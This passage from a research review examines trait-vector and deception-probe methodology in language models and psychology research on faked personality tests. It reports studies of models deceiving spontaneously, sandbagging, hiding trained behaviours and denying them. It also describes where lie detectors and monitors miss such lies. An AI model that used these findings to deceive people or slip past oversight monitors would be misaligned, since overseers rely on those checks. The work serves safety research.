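Researchers need to know what score a meaningless direction would get. Noël took the prompt pairs from one of the earlier studies and randomly swapped labels within pairs, which produces directions with no consistent meaning. These directions scored between 70% and 116% of the study's published values. One reason is that the test prompts look very different from real users' prompts. A classifier using only the words in each prompt could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, so many directions will separate them to some extent.

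The scoring rule also raises the baseline. Noël's rule, taken from the earlier studies, counts AUROCs of 0.4 and 0.6 as equally far from chance and then keeps the best layer. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer of six models. This doesn't contradict Noël, because a random direction is as likely to score 0.4 as 0.6, and these average to 0.5. A control direction is therefore a fair comparison only if it is scored the same way as the real vector.

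One control direction is not enough, because researchers need to see how much the effects of such directions vary. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) reports an effect of 0.601 for one direction in Llama-3.1-8B, while 95% of 100 random replacements had effects between −0.075 and 0.075. Random directions are also useful controls for steering. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B along a random direction changed its rate of correct answers by less than one percentage point.

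Researchers should compare a trait's vector with vectors for other traits as well as with random directions, because it can outperform a random direction without being specific to that trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five vectors, including ones for persistence and for judging risk, and all five mainly made the model act more autonomously. The persistence vector's effect on autonomy was more than twice its effect on persistence, but it would have looked successful if compared only with random directions.

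The other requirement is to use many wordings on both sides of the contrast, with a separate result for each. This need not take much computation. Noël's 36 vectors required only twelve sets of activations per model, because any test average can be paired with any ordinary one. A paper should also state which layers and tokens it used, along with its other processing choices. Lu and colleagues had five pairs of system prompts for each of 240 traits and combined them into one vector per trait. Five is fewer than the nine or more wordings that Noël recommends for comparing models, but it is enough for a first check. Extracting a separate vector from each pair would require no new answers from the model, and the cosine similarities between the five vectors would show how much the result depends on the wording.

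## What is measured when the model refuses to perform the trait?

Rewording a prompt helps only if the model answers the new version. When gpt-oss-20b refused to be "evil", the failure was obvious. Partial refusal can be harder to notice because the researcher still gets a vector, which may represent something other than the trait.

### What refusals do to the average

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for malice and collects 100 answers under the instruction "act maliciously", five to each of 20 questions. Five questions are about petty matters, such as a neighbour's lost wallet, and fifteen are about serious harm. Under the opposite instruction, "act kindly", the model gives another 100 answers, and all of them pass the judge. (These numbers are invented.)

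If the model refuses all 100 malicious requests, n⁺ is zero and there is no vector.

Now suppose the model refuses on all 75 serious occasions and on 13 of the 25 petty ones. The judge passes the other 12 answers, so the researcher gets a vector, but it compares malice about petty matters with kindness about mostly serious ones. If one coordinate of the activations is 1 for a serious topic and 0 for a petty one, the malicious answers average 0 on it and the kind answers average 0.75, so the vector has −0.75 at that coordinate. A monitor using this vector would give a conversation a lower malice score just because it is about something serious. The researcher can correct this by comparing answers to the same questions, but the vector then covers only petty malice.

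*PRISM* (2026) found a similar error in real data. It gave models the same borderline requests under two prompts, one describing the conversation as private and the other as monitored. Among answers that complied, Llama-3.1-8B's activations seemed to lie closer to refusal under the monitored prompt than under the private one, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the model complied more often under monitoring, so the monitored set included requests it usually refused. When the comparison used answers to the same request, the difference in Llama vanished, while about three quarters of the difference in Qwen3-32B remained.

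Requiring a minimum number of answers does not prevent this problem. Lu and colleagues kept a role if the model played it fully in at least ten of the role's 1,200 answers, or partly in at least ten. A role the model nearly always declined could still get a vector, based on whichever questions the model happened to answer.

Judges also make mistakes. Suppose the judge passes the 12 malicious answers and also eight refusals, perhaps because the refusals sound hostile. Let the first coordinate stand for malice and the second for refusing, with malicious answers at (10, 0), refusals at (0, 10) and kind answers at (0, 0). The 20 answers that passed average (6, 4), and subtracting the kind average of (0, 0) leaves (6, 4) as the vector. Projected onto it, a malicious answer scores 8.3 and a plain refusal scores 5.5, so a model that refused everything would look fairly malicious.

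Even a perfect judge may not keep refusal out of the vector, because a kind assistant also declines to help with serious harm. If 40 of the 100 kind answers are refusals, the kind answers average 4 on the refusing coordinate, while the malicious answers average 0. The vector then points partly away from refusing, so adding it would make the model more compliant as well as more malicious.

Trait vectors overlap with refusal in practice. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for ordinary traits with a refusal direction, found by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. The sycophancy vector, for example, pointed partly away from refusal. In five of their six models, the more a vector pointed away from refusal, the more it increased compliance with harmful requests under one type of attack, with correlations of about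 −0.92 to −0.95. They extracted the trait vectors from multiple-choice answers they had filled in themselves, so refusals during extraction cannot explain the overlap. The effects of adding a vector during training are less regular. In Llama-3.1-8B, Tang and colleagues found that a sycophancy vector raised compliance on one set of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%, but lowered it on another from 8.5% to about 6.5%.

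The answers that pass may also be poor examples of malice. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had language models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model deducted points whenever a performance didn't fit the character. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good characters with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models had particular trouble with manipulation and deceit, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. A vector from such performances could detect insults well but polite lies poorly.

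### A map of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues recorded a model's resistance to a trait as a result. They tested 53 traits from research on therapy, personality, teaching and AI agents in both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they calculated a baseline B and a gain Δ. B is the average trait score, from 0 to 100, when the model answers without steering. Δ is the average rise in that score when they add the trait vector at the greatest strength they tried.

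They call a trait natural if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10, meaning the model already shows the trait and steering adds little. A trait is steerable if B is below 70, Δ is at least 10, and the score tends to rise with steering strength in at least one layer. It is intractable if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the method cannot produce a usable vector.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural | steerable | intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural | steerable | intractable |
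|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the table leaves out "evil", which would be a fifth intractable trait in that row.

The natural traits are mostly ones that developers would want. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. The seven included all six natural ones, such as empathy and trustworthiness. The seventh was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. The models differed most on generic traits, where average gains were 21 points in Qwen3-8B and 11 in gpt-oss-20b.

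The intractable label covers two different results. With "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused, so there was no vector to test. A trait can also get the label because its vector has little effect, possibly because the vector is flawed. Since Δ is an average over layers, a vector that raised the score by 40 points at one of five layers and did nothing at the others would have a gain of only 8. Neither result shows that the model lacks the trait.

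The labels also depend on the cutoffs. Moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changed up to ten labels per model. The definitions don't cover every case either. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b had a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, so its gain was too high for "natural" and its baseline was too high for "steerable".

Zeng and colleagues also tried a simpler procedure that uses only the baseline and whether the model refuses, without steering. It reproduced 92.5% of the labels for Qwen3-8B and 88.5% for gpt-oss-20b. Some of this agreement is built in, because both procedures use the same baseline cutoff. Still, much of the map comes from how the models answer without being told to show the trait.

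### A vector from a less restricted relative

Zeng and colleagues derived their "evil" vector from a retrained relative of gpt-oss-20b. That relative averaged 56 out of 100 for evil when instructed to be evil, and 4 under the opposite instruction. When they added the vector to the original model, with no instruction to be evil, the evil score peaked at about 62.

Most answers probably scored close to 0 or 100, so the typical answer was not moderately evil. The standard deviation was 44, and the highest possible with an average of 62 is 49, which would require every answer to score either 0 or 100. The peak is also the best result from many settings, so it overstates the usual effect. In its written reasoning for the remaining refusals, the model started towards harmful content, identified it as harmful and changed course.

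The direction may already have been present in the original model, and the relative only made it possible to find. Or retraining may have created it in the relative, in which case the researchers brought in a direction that the original model did not have.

There are good reasons to think that much of the evil behavior was already latent in the original model. A vector is a fixed list of numbers and cannot contain the text of an evil answer, so the original model must have supplied the words and fitted them to the question. The vector is also the difference between two sets of answers from the same retrained model, so any change that retraining made to all of that model's answers roughly cancels. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that such directions exist in a different model before post-training.

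The idea that safety training leaves harmful material in place is older than persona vectors. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues studied what they called latent misalignment in Llama 2 13B Chat. The model answered 39% of a set of disguised harmful requests, and 56% when they produced text from its earlier layers, skipping later ones. They concluded that safety training adds safeguards at particular layers and does not remove harmful capabilities throughout the model. This shows that the model still had harmful information, but not that it had a tendency to use it.

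The vector may import something from the relative, because retraining may have changed how the relative represents evil answers in particular, and that change would not cancel out. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared a model with a relative that they had retrained on insecure computer code. The original model gave almost no harmful answers, but with a vector from this comparison it gave them in all 16 categories of request tested. Successful transfer therefore doesn't show that the original model uses the direction itself, since this vector measured a change due to retraining and still worked in a model without that retraining. However, most of the categories had nothing to do with code, so the vector probably activated something more general that was already in the original model.

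Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length. Cao and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which random vectors weakened refusal, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model. It would be surprising if disturbance explained all of it, though, because a model that had only stopped refusing would still tell someone to return a neighbour's wallet instead of giving an evil answer.

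Zeng and colleagues also say that a working vector may not be the only or complete representation of the trait, and cite Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that steering cannot identify the model's own direction. A better test would check whether the original model's activations move along the vector when it does something malicious without steering or instruction. Until someone shows that they do, the transfer is good evidence that gpt-oss-20b can write evil answers, but weak evidence that it tends to.

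### Does a refusal hide the trait or express its opposite?

A model might refuse to act maliciously because training has blocked a malicious tendency, or because it has a kind character. It might also refuse out of a separate habit of declining certain requests, which would reveal little about its character.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a vector for a "compliant" persona in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with a refusal direction. The two directions were only weakly opposed, with cosine similarities of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Yet adding the persona vector cut Llama's refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. With the vector added, 56% of Llama's answers were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off-topic.

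Zhong and Li then removed the persona component from the activations. In Llama, this brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but that the persona controls whether the model expresses it. The 96.8% is limited evidence for this, because removing the component at the same layer where they had just added it largely undoes the steering. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and that restored refusals to 85.9% in Llama and 75.7% in Qwen. This supports the claim that the added persona acts through that direction, but not the claim that an ordinary persona controls refusal in the unmodified model.

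The experiment also has little to do with malice. "Compliant" meant giving full answers and its opposite meant withholding them, so the negative instructions were to refuse and deflect. A vector built from that contrast could be expected to reduce refusals. The experiment shows that a refusal can disappear when the model takes on a different manner of answering, without becoming cruel.

Other evidence suggests that refusal is distinct from moral judgement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, the direction for recognising a request as harmful had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the direction for refusing it. Most of the harm direction also lay outside the part of the activation space that represents moral concepts. These representations would probably overlap more if refusal were simply an expression of kindness or disapproval.

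The clearest counterexample is a model that researchers trained to be evil. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this model's activations on the evil vector stayed near their ordinary level when direct malicious instructions failed to get a harmful answer, but rose sharply when other prompts that fitted the evil character succeeded. So a model can have the trait and still refuse, and a monitor that measures the evil vector during that refusal may miss the trait.

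### Refusals as data

Nobody instructs the model to refuse, so a refusal is spontaneous behaviour, unlike the performances used to compute the vector. It is direct evidence that the model is disposed to decline requests of that kind, but not of the malice the researcher is looking for.

The disposition to refuse is itself worth measuring, and it varies greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. On 50 borderline requests that benchmarks label safe, *PRISM* found that Llama-3.1-8B complied 21% of the time when told that the conversation was private, while Llama-3.1-70B complied 89%. Asking for direct answers without disclaimers raised compliance by 38 points in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by 11 in Gemma-3-12B. A study that extracts a trait vector should therefore report the number of refusals for each question and each wording, so that readers can see which answers the vector is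 based on.

Refusals can also provide a control. A researcher can build a vector by comparing refusals given under "act maliciously" with refusals given under an ordinary prompt. Neither set contains a malicious performance, so this vector mainly reflects the difference between the prompts. If it works as well as the malice vector, the malice vector is probably not specific to malice. *PRISM* ran the equivalent check on a direction that was supposed to represent faked compliance in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding that direction raised compliance by 7.4 points per unit of strength, while a direction learned only from refusals raised it by 11.3.

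## Does behaviour on request look the same inside the model as spontaneous behaviour?

Even when a model follows an instruction to show a trait, the resulting vector can measure the disposition only if the activations look similar when the model shows the trait spontaneously, without being told to. Psychologists face a similar question when they tell volunteers to fake a personality test. For language models, most of the evidence comes from studies of deception, where researchers can check an answer against the facts.

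### Training on instructed dishonesty

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on instructed dishonesty in Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on cases where nobody had told the model to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. One system prompt says "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues put the same true statement after both prompts, as if the model had written it, and left out the last five tokens. The probe was trained to identify which prompt preceded the statement from the activations for text such as "The blue whale is the...".

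Every answer in this training data is the beginning of a true statement, so the data contains no lies, and only the instruction differs. The method assumes that the instruction gives the model something like an intention to deceive, and that the model has the same intention when it deceives without being instructed to.

The first results supported this. In one test, the model plays a stock trader that has acted on an illegal tip and then hides this from its manager. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on this test and on another in which the model deliberately underperforms. In the main reported result, it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of others. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.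 The discrepancy doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

The same recipe works much worse in some other settings. When Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B, the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game whose prompt tells the model to lie. On a set of MASK questions, where the pressure to lie comes from the situation, its AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes. With prompts about dishonesty under pressure, the AUROC on the MASK questions rose to 0.697, although the researchers picked those prompts after seeing the results.

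### Testing both directions

Luikham trained some probes on instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B and others on spontaneous deception, then tested each on the other kind of deception. In one instructed scenario, an autonomous delivery vehicle needed remote help to finish a trip. The system prompt tells the model to answer deceptively, and the user asks whether the vehicle finished by itself. The spontaneous scenarios replace the instruction with an incentive to deceive. In one, the model compiles a factory's safety log, and reporting that a guard failure injured a worker would bring heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

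For the spontaneous scenarios, a judge model labelled which answers were deceptive and separated fabrication (stating something false) from omission (leaving out something relevant). The table gives the main results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that the probe classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training answers | Test answers | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
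|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The 0.89 is the best result from several versions of the probe. That version was trained on the last token of the prompt and tested on the answers, at layer 35. The same approach did no better than guessing at layers 20 and 25. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were less fragile, and scored at least 0.82 on instructed deception at all five layers that Luikham tried.

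Telling the types of deception apart was harder still. A probe trained on spontaneous answers correctly classified at least 92% of instructed fabrications, omissions and honest answers. A probe trained on instructed answers correctly classified 99.5% of spontaneous honest answers, but only 39% of omissions and 16% of fabrications. Random guessing among the three types would get 33% of each right. The probe may have learned to detect an instruction to fabricate, and so classified most answers as honest when there was no such instruction.

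Instructed and spontaneous deception also differ in timing. A model instructed to deceive has that information before it writes anything. In the spontaneous scenarios, a probe on the last token of the prompt had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53. Signs of deception that a probe could detect appeared mostly in the answer itself.

### What a cosine of 0.5 means

Luikham's directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, measured over the answer tokens. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the spontaneous direction's squared length that lies along the instructed direction, which is 27% for fabrication and 19% for omission. The rest is at right angles to the instructed direction.

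That is far more than chance, but it is hard to say whether it is high. Noël's vectors for evaluation awareness had an average cosine of only 0.37 when only the wording of the descriptions differed. The comparison is rough because those vectors came from smaller models and from prompts. Still, some of the 60 degrees could come from differences in wording. Testing this would require the cosine between two instructed-deception vectors made from different wordings, which Luikham does not report.

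A cosine is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why one kind of probe transfers better. The size of the signal might. Suppose that a spontaneous lie moves the activations 10 units along the spontaneous direction, and an instructed lie moves them 30 units along the instructed one. With a cosine of 0.5, each vector picks up half of the other movement. The instructed vector registers 5 units for a spontaneous lie, and the spontaneous vector registers 15 units for an instructed lie. If scores for lies and for honest answers both have a standard deviation of 5 and follow a bell curve, the AUROCs are about 0.76 and 0.98. (These numbers are invented.)

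### Steering with each direction

The table shows a judge's average deception ratings, out of 100, for the model when Luikham steered it on scenarios with no instruction to deceive.

| Type | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
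| Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 75.5 | 87.8 |

In the scenarios without instructions, the instructed direction had more effect on fabrication than the spontaneous one. The spontaneous direction transferred only weakly to scenarios where the model was instructed to be honest. Adding it there raised fabrication from about 0 to 22, while adding the instructed direction raised it to 78. The pattern for omission is less clear. The spontaneous direction had slightly more effect in the uninstructed scenarios, and the two directions induced omission about equally well when the model was instructed to be honest.

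The model rarely fabricated without steering, so Luikham also looked separately at the scenarios where it did. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of those answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. These percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, a difference of only three answers. Random directions made 35% honest on average. Subtracting either deception direction therefore does more than disturb the model, but an arbitrary disturbance was enough to remove about a third of the fabrications.

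Spontaneous deception gives better probes, while instructed deception gives better steering vectors. Part of the reason may be that Luikham built the probes with logistic regression, which looks for the best boundary between two groups, and the steering vectors from the difference between the groups' averages. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and the difference between averages was better at steering it, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy. The choice of method can't be the whole explanation, because Luikham applied each method in the same way to instructed and spontaneous deception.

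### A detector that misses nearly all spontaneous lies

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found a much larger gap. They studied whether a lie detector could pick out the answers that most need careful checking when developers train a model on ratings. In their scenarios, someone asks the model about an awkward fact it knows. To get enough lies, they usually added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response", but the model sometimes deceived without one. In the test data, 271 of 2,979 deceptive answers from Llama-3.1-8B were spontaneous, as were 122 of 2,928 from Llama-3.3-70B.

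Across all lies, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model. These scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors catch spontaneous lies, which made up only 4% of the 70B model's total. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and performed at chance on spontaneous ones would also have an AUROC of 0.98.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then calculated a paired AUROC, the chance that a deceptive answer scores higher than a truthful answer to the same scenario. This stops a detector from doing well just by recognising scenarios that tend to produce lies. They tried detectors trained on the model's own answers and on answers from an existing dataset.

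| Model | Source of the detector's training answers | Paired AUROC, spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | The model itself | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Existing dataset | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | The model itself | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Existing dataset | 0.53 |

The same detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed lies. At the threshold the researchers would use in practice, they flagged 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

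Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them are lies. The table compares these detectors with the corrected probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and with Luikham's best instructed-trained probe. Luikham's probe caught, on average, 82% of spontaneous lies and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest answers. The table assumes that the detectors from Hollinsworth and colleagues wrongly flag 1% of honest answers.

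| Detector | Lies flagged, out of 50 | Honest answers flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, 8B | 4 or 5 | 9 or 10 | 32% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, 70B | 1 | 9 or 10 | 10% |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, corrected | 37 | 9 or 10 | 79% |
| Luikham, trained on instructed deception | 41 | 33 | 55% |

Someone who read every answer the 70B detector flagged would find one lie and miss 49. Someone who read ten of the 1,000 answers chosen at random would find at least one lie about 40% of the time.

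Hollinsworth and colleagues do not think this is strong evidence that the detector is broken. They say the lies it misses are subtle and work by omission, euphemism or selective framing. One of their examples supports this. The model knows it has instructions to suppress news from certain outlets, and it describes these instructions to an engineer as "adjustments" that offer "a more curated experience". Another example looks more like a labelling mistake. A religious leader asks how safe donation shipments have been, and both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" answer disclose, in almost the same words, that shipments containing explosives got through undetected. The detector gave both answers a score of 0.09, which seems reasonable.

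Instructed lies may also be unusually easy to detect. Several of the deceptive answers that Hollinsworth and colleagues publish contain stage directions, such as "nervous smile" and "laughs nervously". The researchers don't say which of these answers followed an instruction, but most deceptive answers in the data did. A detector can do well on lies like these by recognising that the model is overacting.

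### The same trait in different characters

An instruction to deceive can also change which character the model is playing, and with it the trait vector. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports that such changes were consistent across traits and personas. A probe built on the default assistant may therefore get worse as the model moves away from that character, which is when a monitor would be most useful. Similarly, a probe built on a character who deceives on command could work less well when the default assistant deceives.

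von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how a probe can confuse a character's prompt with dishonesty. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant would say, although a character who believes a falsehood is not lying in the ordinary sense. The probe trained on instructed dishonesty separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But the true and false answers had followed different system prompts. When the researchers placed both after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

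One reason is that the probe seems to respond to whether an answer follows instructions. In another test, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. On questions like this the probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually rated the correct answer as less truthful. A probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on characters with an incentive to lie did better, with AUROCs of 0.819 with the shared character prompt and 0.393 on the formatting test.

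von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe partly on questions where the instructions required a false answer, so that obedience and truth pointed in opposite directions. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt and 1.00 on the formatting test. Instructed data can therefore produce a good probe if researchers design it so that the instruction does not give away the answer.

### Different mechanisms, a weaker signal or noisier labels

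Instructed and spontaneous deception may use partly different mechanisms, though they probably share some of the same mechanism. The difference in timing, the failure to recognise some types of lie, and the large unshared part of each direction are consistent with a partial difference. But completely separate mechanisms would not explain why probes trained on spontaneous deception work almost perfectly on instructed deception, or why the instructed direction suppresses uninstructed fabrication.

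Alternatively, spontaneous deception may leave a weaker version of the same signal. Luikham suggests this, and the invented example above shows that it could produce the asymmetry. It also fits the subtle lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues describe. However, Luikham's probes had an AUROC of 0.98 when trained and tested on spontaneous answers, so the signal is strong enough to detect. Natarajan and colleagues likewise got at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets when they trained and tested on the same dataset. Some of that success may come from quirks of each dataset, but the results suggest that the standard instructed probes often miss a signal that is there.

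Spontaneous lies are also harder to label, because a judge's opinion may be the only evidence that an answer is deceptive, whereas an instruction to deceive provides independent evidence. If a model deceives spontaneously in 5% of answers, and a judge catches 90% of these but also mislabels 5% of honest answers, about half of the answers labelled deceptive will be honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues sampled a scenario up to ten times until the judge had accepted both a truthful and a deceptive answer, which gives the judge more chances to make such a mistake. When they tested a stronger judge with the same instructions, it agreed with a human on 86% of 50 answers.

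Bad labels probably can't explain all of their results, though. Suppose that a share p of the labelled lies are real, that the detector has an AUROC of A on these, and that it can only guess on the others. The measured AUROC is then

pA + (1 − p)/2

For the 70B model, the detector trained on the model's own answers scored 0.72. Even if its score on real lies (A) was 1, the share of labelled lies that were real (p) must have been at least 44%. If p is 0.44, the other detector's score of 0.53 implies an A of only about 0.57. These figures are approximate because there were only 122 lies, but the other detector seems to have done badly on real lies too.

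Luikham suggests that mislabelling may instead have helped the spontaneous probes generalise, by making them rely less on features specific to their setting. The lies in Luikham's data were also probably clearer, which may explain why Luikham found a smaller gap than Hollinsworth and colleagues did. Luikham's questions were often simple enough to answer with yes or no, and the training data left out answers in which the judge found fabrication and omission equally strong. Hollinsworth and colleagues' answers were longer and often disclosed part of the truth.

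Cooney and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that subtlety and bad labels are not the whole explanation. They trained 13 model organisms to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. One treats the user as female and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender, although its written reasoning shows that it does. The denial is not subtle, and the reasoning confirms that it is correctly labelled as a lie. Yet the detectors that did not read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for instructed lies in the original models. Lies that researchers train into a model may differ from lies that arise on their own.

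Much of what probes learn from instructed deception seems to be the instruction itself. A weaker signal and mislabelled answers probably widen the gap between instructed and spontaneous deception, especially in the results from Hollinsworth and colleagues.

### An experiment that could separate them

A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the answers the same and changing only the instruction. The researcher would collect misleading answers that a model gave spontaneously and pair each with an honest answer to the same question. Human readers would check that the misleading answers are in fact misleading. The researcher would also confirm that the model can answer correctly by asking it each question several times under a neutral prompt, as von Klinski and colleagues did.

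The researcher would then place both answers after the original prompt, and again after the same prompt with an added instruction to deceive. They would train one probe to separate misleading from honest answers with the instruction present, and another to do so without it. They would then test each probe in the other setting, on new scenarios, where the results would differ under each explanation.

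| Cause of the gap | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Different mechanisms | Each probe works in its own setting but transfers poorly, even with identical answers |
| Weaker signal | Transfer is good when the answers match, and both probes miss the subtlest lies |
| Noisier labels | Most of the gap disappears once human labels replace the judge's |
| The instruction itself | A standard instructed probe gives higher deception scores when the instruction is present, even to honest answers |

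Bajwa and Poesio describe a small test set of this general kind, with 27 scenarios in which the same answer to the same question is honest or deceptive depending only on the facts in the system prompt.

Because the model does not choose the supplied answers, this design could miss differences in how a model comes to deceive, which may be the important ones. The researcher should therefore also instruct the model to mislead subtly in its own words, and compare those answers with spontaneous lies that human readers find equally subtle. Removing the direction for instructed deception from the activations would then test whether spontaneous deception depends on it. The researcher should also remove random directions for comparison, since doing so made about a third of Luikham's spontaneous fabrications honest.

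## How does psychology measure traits that people hide?

Psychologists were asking people to act out traits long before anyone asked language models to. In a typical experiment, one group of volunteers answers a personality questionnaire honestly, while another tries to look as good as possible. Job applicants often try to look good without being told to. Faking on instruction differs from faking to get a job, and both are hard to prevent. Psychologists have therefore developed several tests for people who have something to hide, and researchers have recently given versions of some of them to language models.

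### Faking on instruction and faking to get a job

Most of this research concerns the Big Five, a set of broad traits: emotional stability, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness (being organised and dependable). In an ordinary questionnaire, people rate how well statements such as "I finish what I start" describe them. The answer an employer would prefer is usually obvious.

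Researchers measure faking with an effect size, d, which is the difference between the average faked score and the average honest score, divided by the standard deviation. If d is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the average faked score is higher than about 69% of honest scores.

*Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 1999) combined experiments in which researchers told people to fake. The average effect size (d) was 0.50 when one group faked and another answered honestly, and 0.70 when the same people did both. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared real job applicants with non-applicants. The table gives the results for separate groups, as reported in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado,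 2021).

| Trait | People told to fake (d) | Real applicants (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Extraversion | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Applicants shifted less on every trait than people told to fake. They mainly raised their scores on emotional stability and conscientiousness, while people told to fake raised all five traits by similar amounts. Birkeland and colleagues found that the ranking of traits by size of shift changed for certain jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate whatever they think the job requires rather than trying to look good in every way.

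Applicants and non-applicants may also differ in their actual traits, though. If the non-applicants already work for the employer, for example, they have passed a selection process, and the comparison may understate how much applicants fake. Hu and Connelly's *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (2021) avoids this problem by combining 20 studies that tested the same people both as applicants and when little was at stake. The average d was 0.44 for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026). Viswesvaran and Ones found 0.54 and 0.89 in experiments that tested the same people twice. Instructed faking was still larger, but for extraversion the gap was much smaller than the table suggests.

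Averages also hide that some applicants fake and others do not. In *Do applicants fake?*, people took a test when they applied for a job and again later with instructions to be honest. Between 30% and 50% of them had raised their scores as applicants, depending on how strict a criterion the researchers used.

This matters because a uniform rise would leave the ranking of applicants unchanged. Suppose that 40% of applicants raise their scores by 1.1 standard deviations and the rest are honest. The average rises by only 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44. But if the employer hires the top tenth, about 83% of those hired will be fakers, even if fakers and honest applicants are equally conscientious in reality. (These numbers are invented, and assume that honest scores follow a bell curve.)

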